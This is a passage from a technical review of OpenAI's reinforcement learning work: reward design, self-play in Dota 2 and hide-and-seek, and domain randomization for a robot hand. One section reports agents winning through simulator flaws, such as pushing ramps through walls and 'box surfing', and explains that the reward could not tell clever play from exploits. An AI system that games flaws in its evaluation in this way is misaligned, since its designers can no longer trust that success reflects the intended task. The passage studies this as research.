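For a single target, the distance rewards add up to the starting angle minus the final angle. If the block starts 1.6 radians from the target and ends 0.4 away, the total is 1.2 whatever happens in between. If the hand first turns the block the wrong way, to 2.0 radians, it loses 0.4 and earns it back later. Turning the block in a full circle adds nothing to the total, so this reward does not have the bicycle's problem.

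This is very close to potential-based shaping with a potential of −*d*, which would give a reward of *d*<sub>t</sub> − γ*d*<sub>t+1</sub>. The two are identical only when γ = 1. Andrychowicz and colleagues used γ = 0.998, so their reward is lower by 0.002 × *d*<sub>t+1</sub>. This difference acts as a small penalty for every time step the hand spends away from the target. The penalty is at most 0.006 per step, or about 0.6 over the full 8 seconds, and it only encourages the hand to be quick.

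Even with γ = 1, the guarantee would hold only if the potential had the same value at the end of every episode and the reward counted the jump in distance when a new target appears. The hand's reward meets neither condition. Each new target gives the hand a new distance to close for reward, so each success is worth slightly more than the 5-point bonus. This hardly changes the task, because the extra reward is for the same successes as the bonus.

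The penalty for a drop was as large as the bonus for four successes, and a drop also ended the chance to earn more. With a step every 0.08 seconds, the hand's horizon was 0.08/0.002 = 40 seconds, long enough to include several targets. The rewards and horizon therefore favored policies that kept a secure grip while turning the block.

### Hide-and-seek and the human knowledge in the rewards

Baker and colleagues did not reward intermediate skills in hide-and-seek. Apart from the penalty for leaving the play area, the reward depended only on whether the seekers could see a hider. It was still easier to learn from than a single result at the end, because the agents received a score at each of the 144 steps after the preparation phase. The hiders had to learn the value of moving a box during preparation from rewards that began up to 96 steps later. All teammates received the same reward, which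 corresponds to a team spirit of 1.0, but sharing added less noise than in Dota 2 because a team had at most three members.

The Dota 2 reward contained by far the most human knowledge. OpenAI said it consisted mostly of statistics that players use to judge how they are doing. It reflected the team's opinion about how many last hits a tower is worth, but did not specify how to win a fight or when to attack. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that it probably influenced OpenAI Five's style of play. The agents also relied on human knowledge outside the reward, such as the hand-written rules for buying items.

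Some of this knowledge turned out to be unnecessary. At one stage, the heroes tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes, which gave up the resources in the other two. OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and deducted 0.15 points for every second it spent elsewhere, so seven seconds in the wrong lane brought a larger penalty than dying. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents with and without the lane assignments, they found that the assignments had little benefit.

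OpenAI had also used a special reward to teach its one-against-one bot to block creeps, which means standing in front of its own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left a two-against-two agent training during a vacation and returned to find that it had learned the technique without that reward.

The hand's reward required much less knowledge. Andrychowicz and colleagues stress that they built no prior knowledge of manipulation into it, yet the hand still learned several grasps that people use. The designers did have to assume that a smaller angle to the target usually means progress, which is reasonable for turning a block. Dota 2 has no comparable single measure of progress.

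In hide-and-seek, the designers put most of the human knowledge into the arena. They did not reward agents for building shelters, but movable boxes, the ability to lock them in place and a preparation phase made shelters possible.

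## Self-play in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek

The agents in Dota 2 and hide-and-seek learned how to beat good opponents through self-play, which means training against current or past copies of themselves. The rewards did not specify how to do this, and OpenAI used no recordings of human games in either project.

### How an improving opponent sets the difficulty

An agent learns little from an opponent much stronger or weaker than itself. If it wins 99% of its games, for example, the results barely distinguish good actions from bad ones. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it always plays at about the same level. When the agent finds a better tactic, its opponent gains it too, so the agent's next improvement has to beat that tactic. The difficulty rises with the agent's skill, without anyone having to design a series of harder tasks. Researchers call this an autocurriculum.

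However, an agent can beat its latest opponent without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a policy that mostly plays rock loses to one that mostly plays paper, which loses to one that mostly plays scissors, which loses to the first. An agent that trains only against its latest copy can repeat this cycle forever, with each version beating the one before it but being no better than the version three steps earlier.

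An agent can also forget a strategy it has learned, which Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse. Suppose it learns to defend its towers against early attacks. Because the defence works, its copies stop attacking early. Further updates can then erase the defence without reducing its reward in training, leaving the agent vulnerable to a human team that attacks early.

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is one remedy for cycling. Each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, no choice does better than another, so players have no incentive to keep cycling. Berner and colleagues describe their method as similar in spirit, although they played matches with the latest policy rather than an average of past ones.

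### Choosing opponents in Dota 2

OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest parameters and 20% against past versions. Every tenth version joined the pool of past opponents. By April 2019 training had produced more than 220,000 versions, so the pool would have held about 22,000 opponents if OpenAI never removed any.

Most of these were far too weak to be useful. The system therefore gave each past opponent *i* a quality score *q*<sub>i</sub> and selected it with probability

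$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

A new opponent started with the highest score in the pool. If a past opponent won, its score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score fell:

$$q_i \leftarrow q_i - \frac{\eta}{N p_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of past opponents and η was 0.01. Dividing by *p*<sub>i</sub> corrects for how often the system selects each opponent. In a pool of 100, an opponent with a 2% chance of selection loses 0.005 points per defeat, and one with a 0.1% chance loses 0.1. The rarer opponent loses 20 times as much per defeat but plays a twentieth as often, so the average rate at which an opponent's score falls depends only on the fraction of their games that the current agent wins.

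Suppose the agent always beats opponent A but beats opponent B only half the time, and both start with the same score. After 20,000 games against this pool of 100 opponents, A's score will have fallen about one point more than B's, and the agent will play B about 2.7 times as often as A. Scores never rise, but an opponent the agent rarely plays can still regain a larger share of the games. If the agent forgets how to beat it, its score stops falling while the others continue to drop.

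The scores also showed how fast the agent was improving. Early in training, old versions soon stopped being useful as opponents, and nearly all selections went to recent ones. Later, the selections spread over many more past versions, which Berner and colleagues took as a sign that progress had slowed.

OpenAI published no comparison with pure self-play or with other proportions of past opponents, so it is unknown how much the past opponents helped. DeepMind used a more elaborate method for AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II that it developed at the same time, training a league of agents in which some had to beat particular subsets of the others. OpenAI Five reached professional level without a league, but it only had to master 17 heroes.

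### Exploration in Dota 2

Self-play can't prepare an agent for a tactic that neither side ever tries. To make the agents try more, OpenAI added an entropy bonus to the PPO objective. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

$$S = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 1.39. If one action has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. OpenAI multiplied the entropy by a coefficient, normally 0.01, so the even policy would gain only about 0.012 more than the other. A difference that small matters mainly when the actions are about equally good, and then it keeps the policy from settling on one too soon.

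Berner and colleagues found that an entropy bonus coefficient of 0.01 worked best in early training. Higher values did much worse because they made the agent's actions too random. Lower values slowed learning, but the agent still learned even with no bonus. In the long runs, OpenAI lowered the coefficient as training went on.

The bonus varies individual decisions, so a policy is still very unlikely to complete by chance a long sequence of actions that is rewarded only at the end, such as killing Roshan. Roshan is a powerful neutral creature that waits in a fixed place on the map. Early in training the heroes were too weak to kill it, and by the time they were strong enough they had learned to avoid it. OpenAI therefore randomized Roshan's health between zero and the full amount, so that even weak heroes sometimes killed it and collected the reward.

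OpenAI varied many other parts of the game for the same purpose, and also to prepare the agent for the variety of human play. Heroes started with slightly different levels, gold, armour, speed and other attributes. The system drew both teams at random from the hero pool and altered the scripted shopping lists by adding, removing or swapping items. These item changes usually made a team weaker than one with the carefully chosen standard set.

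The random lane assignments were also part of this effort, although a later test showed little benefit from them. Berner and colleagues published no such test for randomizing Roshan's health or the starting attributes, which may have been just as unnecessary.

OpenAI did test the size of the hero pool, and a larger pool slowed training only modestly. With 80 heroes instead of 17, early training ran at about 0.8 times the speed, so the agent needed roughly 25% more versions to reach a given rating. The ratings came from games with only five heroes, which all the runs had trained on. The test therefore shows how much the extra heroes slowed learning with those five, but not how well the agent played the other 75.

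### The hide-and-seek arena and its agents

Hide-and-seek relied on self-play far more heavily than Dota 2 did, because its reward depended only on who could see whom. Baker and colleagues built the arena in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and generated a new layout of walls and rooms for each game. Some boxes were long enough to serve as walls. The seekers could not move during the preparation phase, so the hiders had time to run away or rearrange the arena.

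Each agent saw the positions and velocities of objects and other agents only if they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. It also had 30 distance sensors spaced evenly around its body. It moved by applying a force to itself.

The number of visible objects and agents changed constantly, which is awkward for an ordinary network with a fixed list of inputs. Baker and colleagues used attention, the mechanism used in language models, but applied it to objects and agents instead of words. The network turned each box, ramp and agent into a vector. Attention then updated each vector with information from the others, weighted by learned relevance, and left out anything the agent could not see. The network pooled the results into one vector and passed it to a memory layer, whose output was used to choose an action. The same network could therefore handle three boxes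 or nine, in any order.

The hiders and seekers all shared the same policy parameters, but each agent acted on its own observations and memory. Giving each agent separate parameters produced the same strategies but took more games.

The value network received information about the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agent. Without this information, training never got past the third of the six phases described below. This is likely because a hider inside a shelter can't see a seeker approaching with a ramp. If the value network had the same limited view, the sudden loss would be hard to distinguish from bad luck and hard to trace to the hider's earlier failure to deal with the ramp.

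### Six phases of strategy

The table gives the approximate number of games before each strategy appeared. The figures for the last two phases come from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Phase | Games | New strategy | Pressure behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | The reward for seeing or staying out of sight |
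| 2 | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | Seekers had become good at chasing |
| 3 | 100 million | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb over the wall | Seekers could not open or see into a locked shelter |
| 4 | 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before hiding | A shelter was no protection while seekers could use a ramp |
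| 5 | Almost 390 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | Seekers could no longer move the ramps |
| 6 | 458 million | Hiders lock every box before the seekers can move | Any loose box could carry a seeker |

Agents could ride boxes, which OpenAI called box surfing, because they could apply a force to themselves even when not touching the ground. If an agent grabbed the box it was standing on and pushed itself forward, the box moved with it.

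Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last. Nearly 280 million more games passed before the next strategy appeared, so an experiment a quarter as long would have found only four strategies. Their standard run reached phase four after 31.7 billion steps and 34 hours. The 458 million games before phase six are about 110 billion steps, or roughly five days at the same speed. Baker and colleagues think the agents needed so much play because the reward is only indirectly connected to behaviour such as moving a ramp.

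The sequence also depended on varied layouts. When Baker and colleagues reduced the randomness, fewer phases appeared, and the hiders sometimes used a cruder strategy, such as running away while holding a box as a shield.

*AutoDIME* (2022) repeated part of the result in a simpler arena with two hiders, two seekers and a room in one corner. A second program selected the training layouts, and the agents went through the first four phases in the same order. The hiders' reward fell when the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders built their first barricades, fell when the seekers used ramps and rose again when the hiders dragged the ramps inside. The last change came after about 40 million games, fewer than in the original. The published curve is from a single run, and the arena and the choice of layouts both differed from the original, so the lower number does not mean that the training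 method was more efficient.

### Exploiting the simulator

The agents also won in ways the designers had not wanted. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such incidents, describes early versions of the arena that had no outer boundary. Hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. To stop this, OpenAI enclosed the arena and added the penalty for leaving it.

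Hiders later found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner of the arena at just the right angle, the simulator let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. According to Packt Hub, seekers could launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

These incidents have different causes. Ramps pass through walls because the simulator calculates contact between objects imperfectly. Agents could run endlessly because the early rules allowed it. Box surfing resulted from the way OpenAI had defined movement, and Baker and colleagues list it both as the fifth phase and among the agents' exploits of small inaccuracies in the environment. Two of the six phases therefore depend on a quirk, because hiders would have had no reason to lock every box without box surfing.

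Self-play makes such flaws more likely to surface, because each team gains from anything that defeats the other and training continues for hundreds of millions of games. The reward is the same whether a team wins through a clever strategy or a flaw in the simulation. Dharna and colleagues point out that people use common sense and respect unwritten limits when they play, while a trained agent is bound only by the rules in the program. OpenAI had to find the flaws by watching the agents and then fix the simulation.

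### Competition compared with novelty

Intrinsic motivation, an alternative to competition, rewards an agent for exploring. Baker and colleagues tested a simple form that counts how often the agent has visited each state and gives larger rewards for those it has visited less often. They measured how far the agents and boxes moved as a rough sign of whether the agents were interacting meaningfully with their surroundings.

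The result depended on what counted as a state. When a state was only the boxes' positions on the floor, agents moved around a lot and pushed boxes to new places. When Baker and colleagues added rotation and velocity, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, movement dropped sharply, especially for the boxes. With so many variables, almost every situation is new, so an agent can collect the reward without touching a box. Random network distillation, a method designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better than counting states defined by everything the agents could observe.

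Baker and colleagues concluded that rewarding novelty works only if a designer first picks out the interesting parts of the world, and that competition needs less of this help. Dharna and colleagues describe a case that illustrates the difficulty. Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in the game Pokémon Red for seeing unfamiliar screens. It left the first room quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept changing the screen slightly. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new.

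However, the comparison is too narrow to fully support the conclusion. It covers two methods from 2019 or earlier, and distance moved is a weak measure of skill because a good shelter stays still once the hiders have locked it. Competitive training also needed help from designers, as the endless running had shown.

### Five transfer tests

Progress in self-play is hard to measure. A hider's reward may stay level because both teams are improving or because neither is. Ratings such as TrueSkill can show that an agent is getting stronger, but not whether it has learned something new or only improved an old skill. OpenAI therefore proposed testing agents on other tasks.

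Baker and colleagues built five tests from the same kinds of objects and actions as hide-and-seek. They replaced the final layer of networks trained on hide-and-seek, then trained the networks further on each test. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained for novelty and with randomly initialized networks. In the counting test, they froze the existing network and trained only a new output that read its memory.

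| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Lock and return | Find and lock a box among six rooms, then go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to move between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
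| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked places | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random parameters, but slightly slower learning |

The last result is the most damaging because these agents had spent millions of games building shelters, yet they learned to build one around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents without that experience. Each comparison used only three runs per method, so the small differences in the other tests are also uncertain.

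Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the game to be reused. If so, a network that has learned to keep track of objects and rooms can help with a new task, but its skill at placing boxes remains tied to hiding from seekers. Tests on networks saved during each phase fit this explanation fairly well. Scores on navigation and memory tasks rose as hide-and-seek training progressed, while manipulation scores were unrelated to progress and counting improved only temporarily.

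### Tool use or a search through the designers' options

The agents moved objects to reach places and block sight lines, which is tool use in the ordinary sense. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI supplied the tools. The ramps were tall enough to get agents over the walls, and an agent could grab a box with one action and lock it in place with another. Over 458 million games, trial and error was likely to find the useful combinations.

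Some details of the design partly support this objection. Baker and colleagues report that giving each agent its own lock, instead of one shared by its team, or lowering the minimum number of long boxes could greatly increase the amount of play needed. They also acknowledge that the space of strategies is "inherently bounded" and that the arena as built will probably not produce a seventh phase.

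Baker and colleagues defend the work by saying that they did not plan the sequence of strategies. OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment supported some of them, and box surfing surprised the whole team. The researchers present the work as a proof of concept that competition and a simple reward can lead to behaviour people recognize. They say others can add objects and rules to the arena to see whether the sequence continues. They also tried several variants of the game and saw tool use in those too.

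In Quanta Magazine, Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, saw no groundbreaking methods and asked whether the hide-and-seek result was surprising after Dota 2 and StarCraft. He was right about the methods, since the project used PPO, self-play and Rapid much as OpenAI Five had. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the project, answered that these agents did more than learn to win, because they also taught themselves to make tools for winning.

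Marc Toussaint of the University of Stuttgart asked whether such work aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to reproduce the ability of people and other animals to solve new problems. The shelter test suggests that these agents were fitted to a niche. Bowen Baker told the magazine that they were very far from anything the team would call intelligent. The agents made real discoveries within the arena, but there is little evidence that they gained a general ability to use tools.

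In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained AI model reached two of the same strategies as OpenAI's agents. It played both one hider and one seeker, who took turns instead of moving at the same time. The model saw the arena only through generated first-person pictures and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, it reviewed what had happened in each role and wrote down lessons for the next round. The hider built a shelter within 20 games and the seeker used a ramp to cross a wall within 50, compared with about 25 million and 100 million games for OpenAI's agents.

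Chi and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as a ratio of learning efficiency. Their model already knew from earlier training what ramps and shelters are for and only had to learn how to handle them in this arena, whereas OpenAI's agents started with random parameters and no notion of an object. The experiment therefore can't determine whether self-play invents tools, but it does show that a player with ordinary knowledge of ramps and walls finds the early strategies quickly. OpenAI's agents thus used most of their 100 million games to acquire knowledge that the newer model already had.

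## Training a real robot hand in simulation

Simulator flaws mattered more for the robot hand than for hide-and-seek because the hand's policy had to work on a real machine, where any habit that depended on a simulation error would fail. Alex Irpan, who had tried similar methods in robotics, reviewed the project in a blog post, and his timeline shows how much harder the real hand was to control than the simulated one. OpenAI took two months in 2017 to solve a Rubik's cube with a simulated hand. It then needed another year to turn a wooden block with the real hand, and 14 more months to handle a real Rubik's cube.

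### The gap between simulator and robot

In the real hand, 20 motors at the base pull 40 tendons to move the joints. The 2018 simulation applied torque directly to the joints instead. Tendons have slack, so a motor can turn a little before the joint moves. The simulation lacked this effect, called backlash. It also treated every surface as rigid, although real fingertips give way under pressure.

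OpenAI couldn't avoid these errors by training on the real robot, because learning the task took about 100 years of experience and the hand broke often even during short tests. The team instead used domain randomization, training in many simulations with varied physics and appearance. If a policy can control thousands of simulated hands that differ in friction, weight and delay, the real hand may be similar enough to some of them for the policy to control it too.

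### The 2018 recipe

Andrychowicz and colleagues drew new physical properties at the start of every episode and kept them fixed until it ended:

| Property | Range, relative to the standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the block | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the block and the parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping of the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |
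| Gravity | Random error of about 0.4 m/s² in each direction |

The team also added errors to what the policy observed. The block's reported position had one error, typically 5 mm, that stayed fixed for the whole episode and another of about 1 mm that changed at every step. Each motor had a 50% chance of responding one step (80 milliseconds) late. The team also added a simple model of backlash, small random pushes on the block, and moments when the tracking system lost sight of a fingertip.

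The policy received only the positions of the fingertips, the block's position and the rotation still needed to reach the target. The team did not use the hand's touch sensors because they would have been difficult to simulate. These sensors measure the fluid pressure inside the fingertip, which also changes with temperature and air pressure.

Friction and weight stayed the same throughout an episode, so a policy with memory could in principle infer them from the first few movements. The team therefore gave the policy a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer.

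The value network received much more information than the policy, including the exact joint angles and the speeds of the joints and the block. If the block is starting to slide, its speed helps the value network predict a drop, which makes the advantage estimates more accurate. The policy didn't receive these measurements because the real robot can't make them reliably.

Each action set 20 target angles relative to the hand's current position. The team divided the range of each angle into 11 bins, so the network produced 220 probabilities and drew one bin for each angle. This worked much better than drawing from a continuous bell curve. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested that separate probabilities are more flexible. For example, separate probabilities can make moving a finger left and moving it right both more likely than keeping it still, which a bell curve can't do because it has only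 one peak.

The first version located the block with markers and a motion-capture system, which is practical only in a laboratory. To replace the markers, the team trained a separate vision network to estimate the block's position and orientation from three cameras. The training images were rendered from a million simulated states, with random lighting, materials and camera positions. The network's average error was 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on rendered images, and 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm on real ones.

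A later test with the Rubik's cube shows how much the varied pictures mattered. Akkaya and colleagues found that a vision network trained without them misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation but by 129 degrees in reality, which is no better than random guessing (about 127 degrees on average). A network trained with varied pictures was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

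### The block trials

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested each policy in 10 trials on the real hand. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target or completed 50 rotations in a row. The policy trained with the full method reached a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, with individual trials ranging from 1 to 50. Its median in simulation was 50.

The team then trained policies without some parts of the recipe:

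| Training simulation | Mean rotations | Median rotations |
|---|---|---|
| All randomizations | 18.8 | 13 |
| No observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 3.5 | 2 |
| No backlash, delays or other added effects | 3.5 | 2 |
| No randomizations | 1.1 | 0 |

Trials of these five policies alternated on the same robot, so wear and repairs are unlikely to explain the differences. Each result comes from a single training run, but the gap between the first and last rows is too large to be luck alone. The best of the ten trials without randomizations reached 6 rotations.

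Adding observation noise during training made little clear difference when motion capture tracked the block, because motion capture is very accurate. The noise mattered more when the less accurate vision network located the block, and training without it cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

With all the randomizations, the policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to perform as well as it did after about 3 years in a single simulation. Training time rose from 1.5 hours to 50, so the policy spent most of its training learning to cope with different physics.

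The method worked less well with other objects. The hand achieved a median of 5 rotations with an octagonal prism and never more than a few with a ball. The team had not randomized the simulator's settings for rolling and thought this might explain the failure with the ball.

Memory also seemed to help. The median was 13 with memory in both networks, 3.5 with memory only in the value network and 3 with none. However, the team ran these trials at different times, and later results show that changes to the hand could have an equally large effect. In simulation, which gives better evidence, policies with and without memory learned equally well when the physics was fixed, but the policy with memory did better when the physics varied.

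### How ADR chooses the ranges

Someone still had to choose the randomization ranges. If they are too narrow, the policy fails on the robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn. The 2018 team spent months adjusting them. Akkaya and colleagues automated this work with ADR, which works as follows:

1. Every parameter starts at a single value, mostly taken from measurements of the real hand. Training begins in one simulation.
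2. In about half of the episodes, ADR tests a boundary. It picks one parameter at random, sets it to the lower or upper end of its range, and draws the other parameters from within their ranges. In the remaining episodes, it draws all of them from within their ranges.
3. After each boundary test, ADR records how many targets the policy reached.
4. Once it has 240 results for the same boundary, it averages them. An average of 20 or more moves that boundary outward by 0.02, and an average of 10 or less moves it inward by 0.02. Anything in between leaves it in place. ADR then discards the results and starts collecting again.

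The size of the Rubik's cube shows how this works. ADR controlled it through a parameter λ:

$$\text{size} = 57\text{ mm} \times e^{0.15\lambda}$$

Both ends of the range start at λ = 0, so every cube is 57 mm wide at first. If the policy averages 23 successes in the tests at the upper end, that end moves to 0.02, or 57.2 mm. After 24 more such increases, it reaches 0.50, or 61.4 mm. If the policy then averages only 9 successes with cubes of that size, the upper end moves back to 0.48, or 61.3 mm, and ADR tests it again. The lower end moves independently.

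By the end of training, the range was 49 to 66 mm, so λ ran from about −1 to +1. Each end of the range took about 50 steps to reach, and therefore at least 12,000 test episodes. For the block, ADR widened the size range to about 16% either side of normal, compared with 5% in the manual ranges. Gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s².

ADR can only vary effects that the simulator includes. To prepare the policy for other effects, the team used a second network and gave it new random parameters for every episode. This network altered the hand's movements and pushed the object in ways that depended on the positions of the fingers and the object. Random networks prepared the policy for the real robot better than networks trained to make the policy fail, probably because they produced more varied disturbances.

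Starting with narrow ranges also made learning faster. Akkaya and colleagues took ranges that ADR had reached in an earlier run and trained new policies on them from the start. In simulation, all of these policies improved more slowly than one trained with ADR, and those trained on the widest ranges improved most slowly.

### ADR compared with manual ranges

The team measured the overall amount of randomization as an entropy:

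$$H = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ln\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

Here *d* is the number of parameters, and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>L</sup> and φ<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup> are the lower and upper ends of each range. *e*<sup>H</sup> is a typical range width. A width of 1 could mean that λ varies from −0.5 to 0.5. The table shows the results of 10 trials per policy on the block task.

| Policy | Training time | Typical range width | Mean rotations | Median rotations |
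|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original trials | 50 hours | Not published | 18.8 | 13 |
| 2018 policy, rerun in 2019 | No further training | Not published | 4.0 | 2 |
| New policy with the 2018 manual ranges | 13.8 days | At most 0.71 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | 0.41 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | 0.87 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 1.13 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, extra large | Not published | 1.36 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
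| ADR, largest | Not published | 1.48 | 32.0 | 42 |

The 2018 policy's median fell from 13 to 2 although its parameters had not changed. In the meantime, the team had covered more of each fingertip with rubber, enlarged a pulley in the wrist, replaced the parts that tighten the tendons and adjusted the limits on motor force. Akkaya and colleagues presumed that changes to both the hand and the simulation caused the drop. But changing the simulation can't affect how a finished policy performs on the real hand, so the changes to the hand and its control system are more likely causes.

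The most direct comparison gave ADR and the manual ranges the same network, settings and training time. ADR reached a median of 11.5 and the manual ranges a median of 1, but the team had not adjusted those ranges to the altered hand. In 2018, when the ranges suited the hand, they had produced a median of 13. At this scale, therefore, ADR mainly removed the need for months of manual adjustment.

The median of 42 came from a policy that trained for much longer and on more machines. No policy with manual ranges received as much training, so this result can't show how much of the improvement came from ADR. The policy was still unreliable. Four of its trials reached the limit of 50 rotations, but another four ended after 13 or fewer.

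### How much calibration still mattered

In both projects, the team also worked to make the basic simulation accurate. In 2018, they recorded a few minutes of finger movements on the robot, replayed the same commands in the simulator and adjusted 264 parameter values until the simulated joint angles matched the real ones as closely as possible.

In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues found that the simulated fingers still bent incorrectly. The two outer joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, whereas in the real hand the joint nearer the palm bends first. They added a simulated tendon and pulleys to each finger and calibrated the model again. They tested the change on a simplified Rubik's cube with two movable parts. Over 10 trials per policy, the mean number of face rotations rose from 4.8 to 14.3, and the median from 5 to 15.5.

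Irpan called this improvement pivotal and argued that randomization does not free engineers from designing a good simulator. If a simulator leaves out magnetism, no amount of varied friction will teach a policy how two magnets move. In Irpan's view, domain randomization exchanges some engineering time for computing time, and how well the exchange works depends on what the simulator leaves out. Irpan also thought it wasteful to use real data only for calibration, because training on some of it could reveal effects that nobody had thought to simulate. (Irpan wrote that ADR never narrows its ranges, but the published algorithm does.)

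The calibration result supports Irpan's main point, at least for the hand. The cube needed less precision. The team matched its behaviour only roughly, bevelled the edges of its pieces because pieces with sharp edges turned too poorly, and left the rest to ADR. The random networks only partly answer the magnet objection. A policy trained with them can learn to recover from unexpected pushes, but not to anticipate a particular force that is always present.

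### Does the policy learn during deployment?

OpenAI reported that the hand's policy learned while it was in use, and called this emergent meta-learning. The parameters stay fixed on the robot, so any such learning has to take place in the network's memory. Akkaya and colleagues meant that the policy infers the physical properties of the hand and cube it is controlling, not that it learns new tasks.

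OpenAI tested whether the policy learned during a trial by running 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. OpenAI averaged only the trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise the most difficult simulations would have dropped out of the average early, and it would have improved even if the policy had learned nothing.

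The first flip was also slow because the cube started in a random position. To separate this from learning, the team disrupted the trials after the 10th and 30th flips in one of three ways:

| Disruption | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Erase the policy's memory | The next flip was slower, then times recovered |
| Draw new physical properties | Times rose and recovered in the same way, with more failures than after a memory reset |
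| Disable a random joint | Failures jumped, then gradually became rarer |

When a joint failed partway through a trial, performance never quite recovered to the level seen when a joint was disabled from the start. Akkaya and colleagues suggested that the policy's memory may have become fixed on the earlier conditions, or that the policy had less time to adjust.

They also trained a small separate network to predict physical properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but within seconds they were right more than 80% of the time. Accuracy for the cube's mass reached only 50–60%. In the block task, size predictions after 4.8 seconds were 68% accurate for the policy with the narrowest ADR ranges and 83% accurate for one with much wider ranges.

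The memory reset is the most direct evidence, because nothing else in the simulation changed. It doesn't show which information in the memory mattered, since the policy also needed its memory to estimate how fast the cube was moving. The prediction test shows that the memory contained information about size, but not that the policy used it. Together, the tests are good evidence that the policy adapted in simulation. The evidence from the real hand is weaker. The team noticed that the hand seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, but did not measure this.

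### GPU simulators and later robot hands

Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021), in *Isaac Gym*, moved both the simulation and the training to one GPU, which can simulate thousands of hands at once without copying data to and from a CPU. Working at the chipmaker Nvidia, they used PPO to reproduce the block task in simulation:

| Policy | Successes in a row | Time on one Nvidia A100 GPU | Time on OpenAI's 6,144 CPU cores and 8 GPUs |
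|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 20 | Under 1 hour | 30 hours |
| With memory | 37 | Just under 6 hours | About 17 hours |

The tasks were not identical. Makoviychuk and colleagues used a newer GPU, continuous actions and a different reward, and they left out backlash and action delays. In OpenAI's trials, removing those two effects along with several others had cut the median on the real hand from 13 to 2. Makoviychuk and colleagues did not test their policies on a real Shadow Hand, and the policies might have failed there because of these omissions.

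Handa, Allshire and colleagues, also at Nvidia, did transfer their policy to a real robot in *DeXtreme* (2022). They trained the policy and a vision system in simulation, using Isaac Gym for the physics, then used both to turn a block with a four-fingered Allegro Hand. Their result shows that the approach could work with a different hand and simulator from OpenAI's.

Training in simulation has since become common, although turning a block is no longer the usual test. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that 54 used reinforcement learning in simulation. About half of those first trained a policy with information unavailable on the robot, then trained a second policy to imitate it using only cameras and joint sensors. OpenAI did not need this second stage because it gave the extra information only to the value network.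 Of the surveyed papers, 8 of the 11 from 2022 studied turning an object in the hand, but only 3 of the 34 from 2025 did. In 22 of those 34, the robot learned from human demonstrations.

Some recent projects combine demonstrations with PPO. In *DexWeave*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) converted recordings of people handling objects into target movements for a humanoid robot. They then used PPO to train one policy for its body and hands, with a value network that received extra information from the simulator, and ran the resulting policies on a real Unitree G1 robot. *Ego2Real* (2026) also starts from human movements, to train policies for two hands. Each policy was trained with PPO on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, which ran 4,096 simulations at once, for about 980 million steps in total. OpenAI's 100 years of block turning amount to about 39 billion steps, but the tasks and starting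 points differ too much to compare efficiency.

The methods still resemble OpenAI's. *Dex-One2Many* (2026) describes a policy trained with PPO, a privileged value network, varied mass and friction, noisy observations and delays. The policy worked on a real hand without any training on the hardware. Calibration also remains part of the process. The system in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) combines broad randomization with a measured model of the motors and manual adjustments to the simulated hand's masses and shapes.

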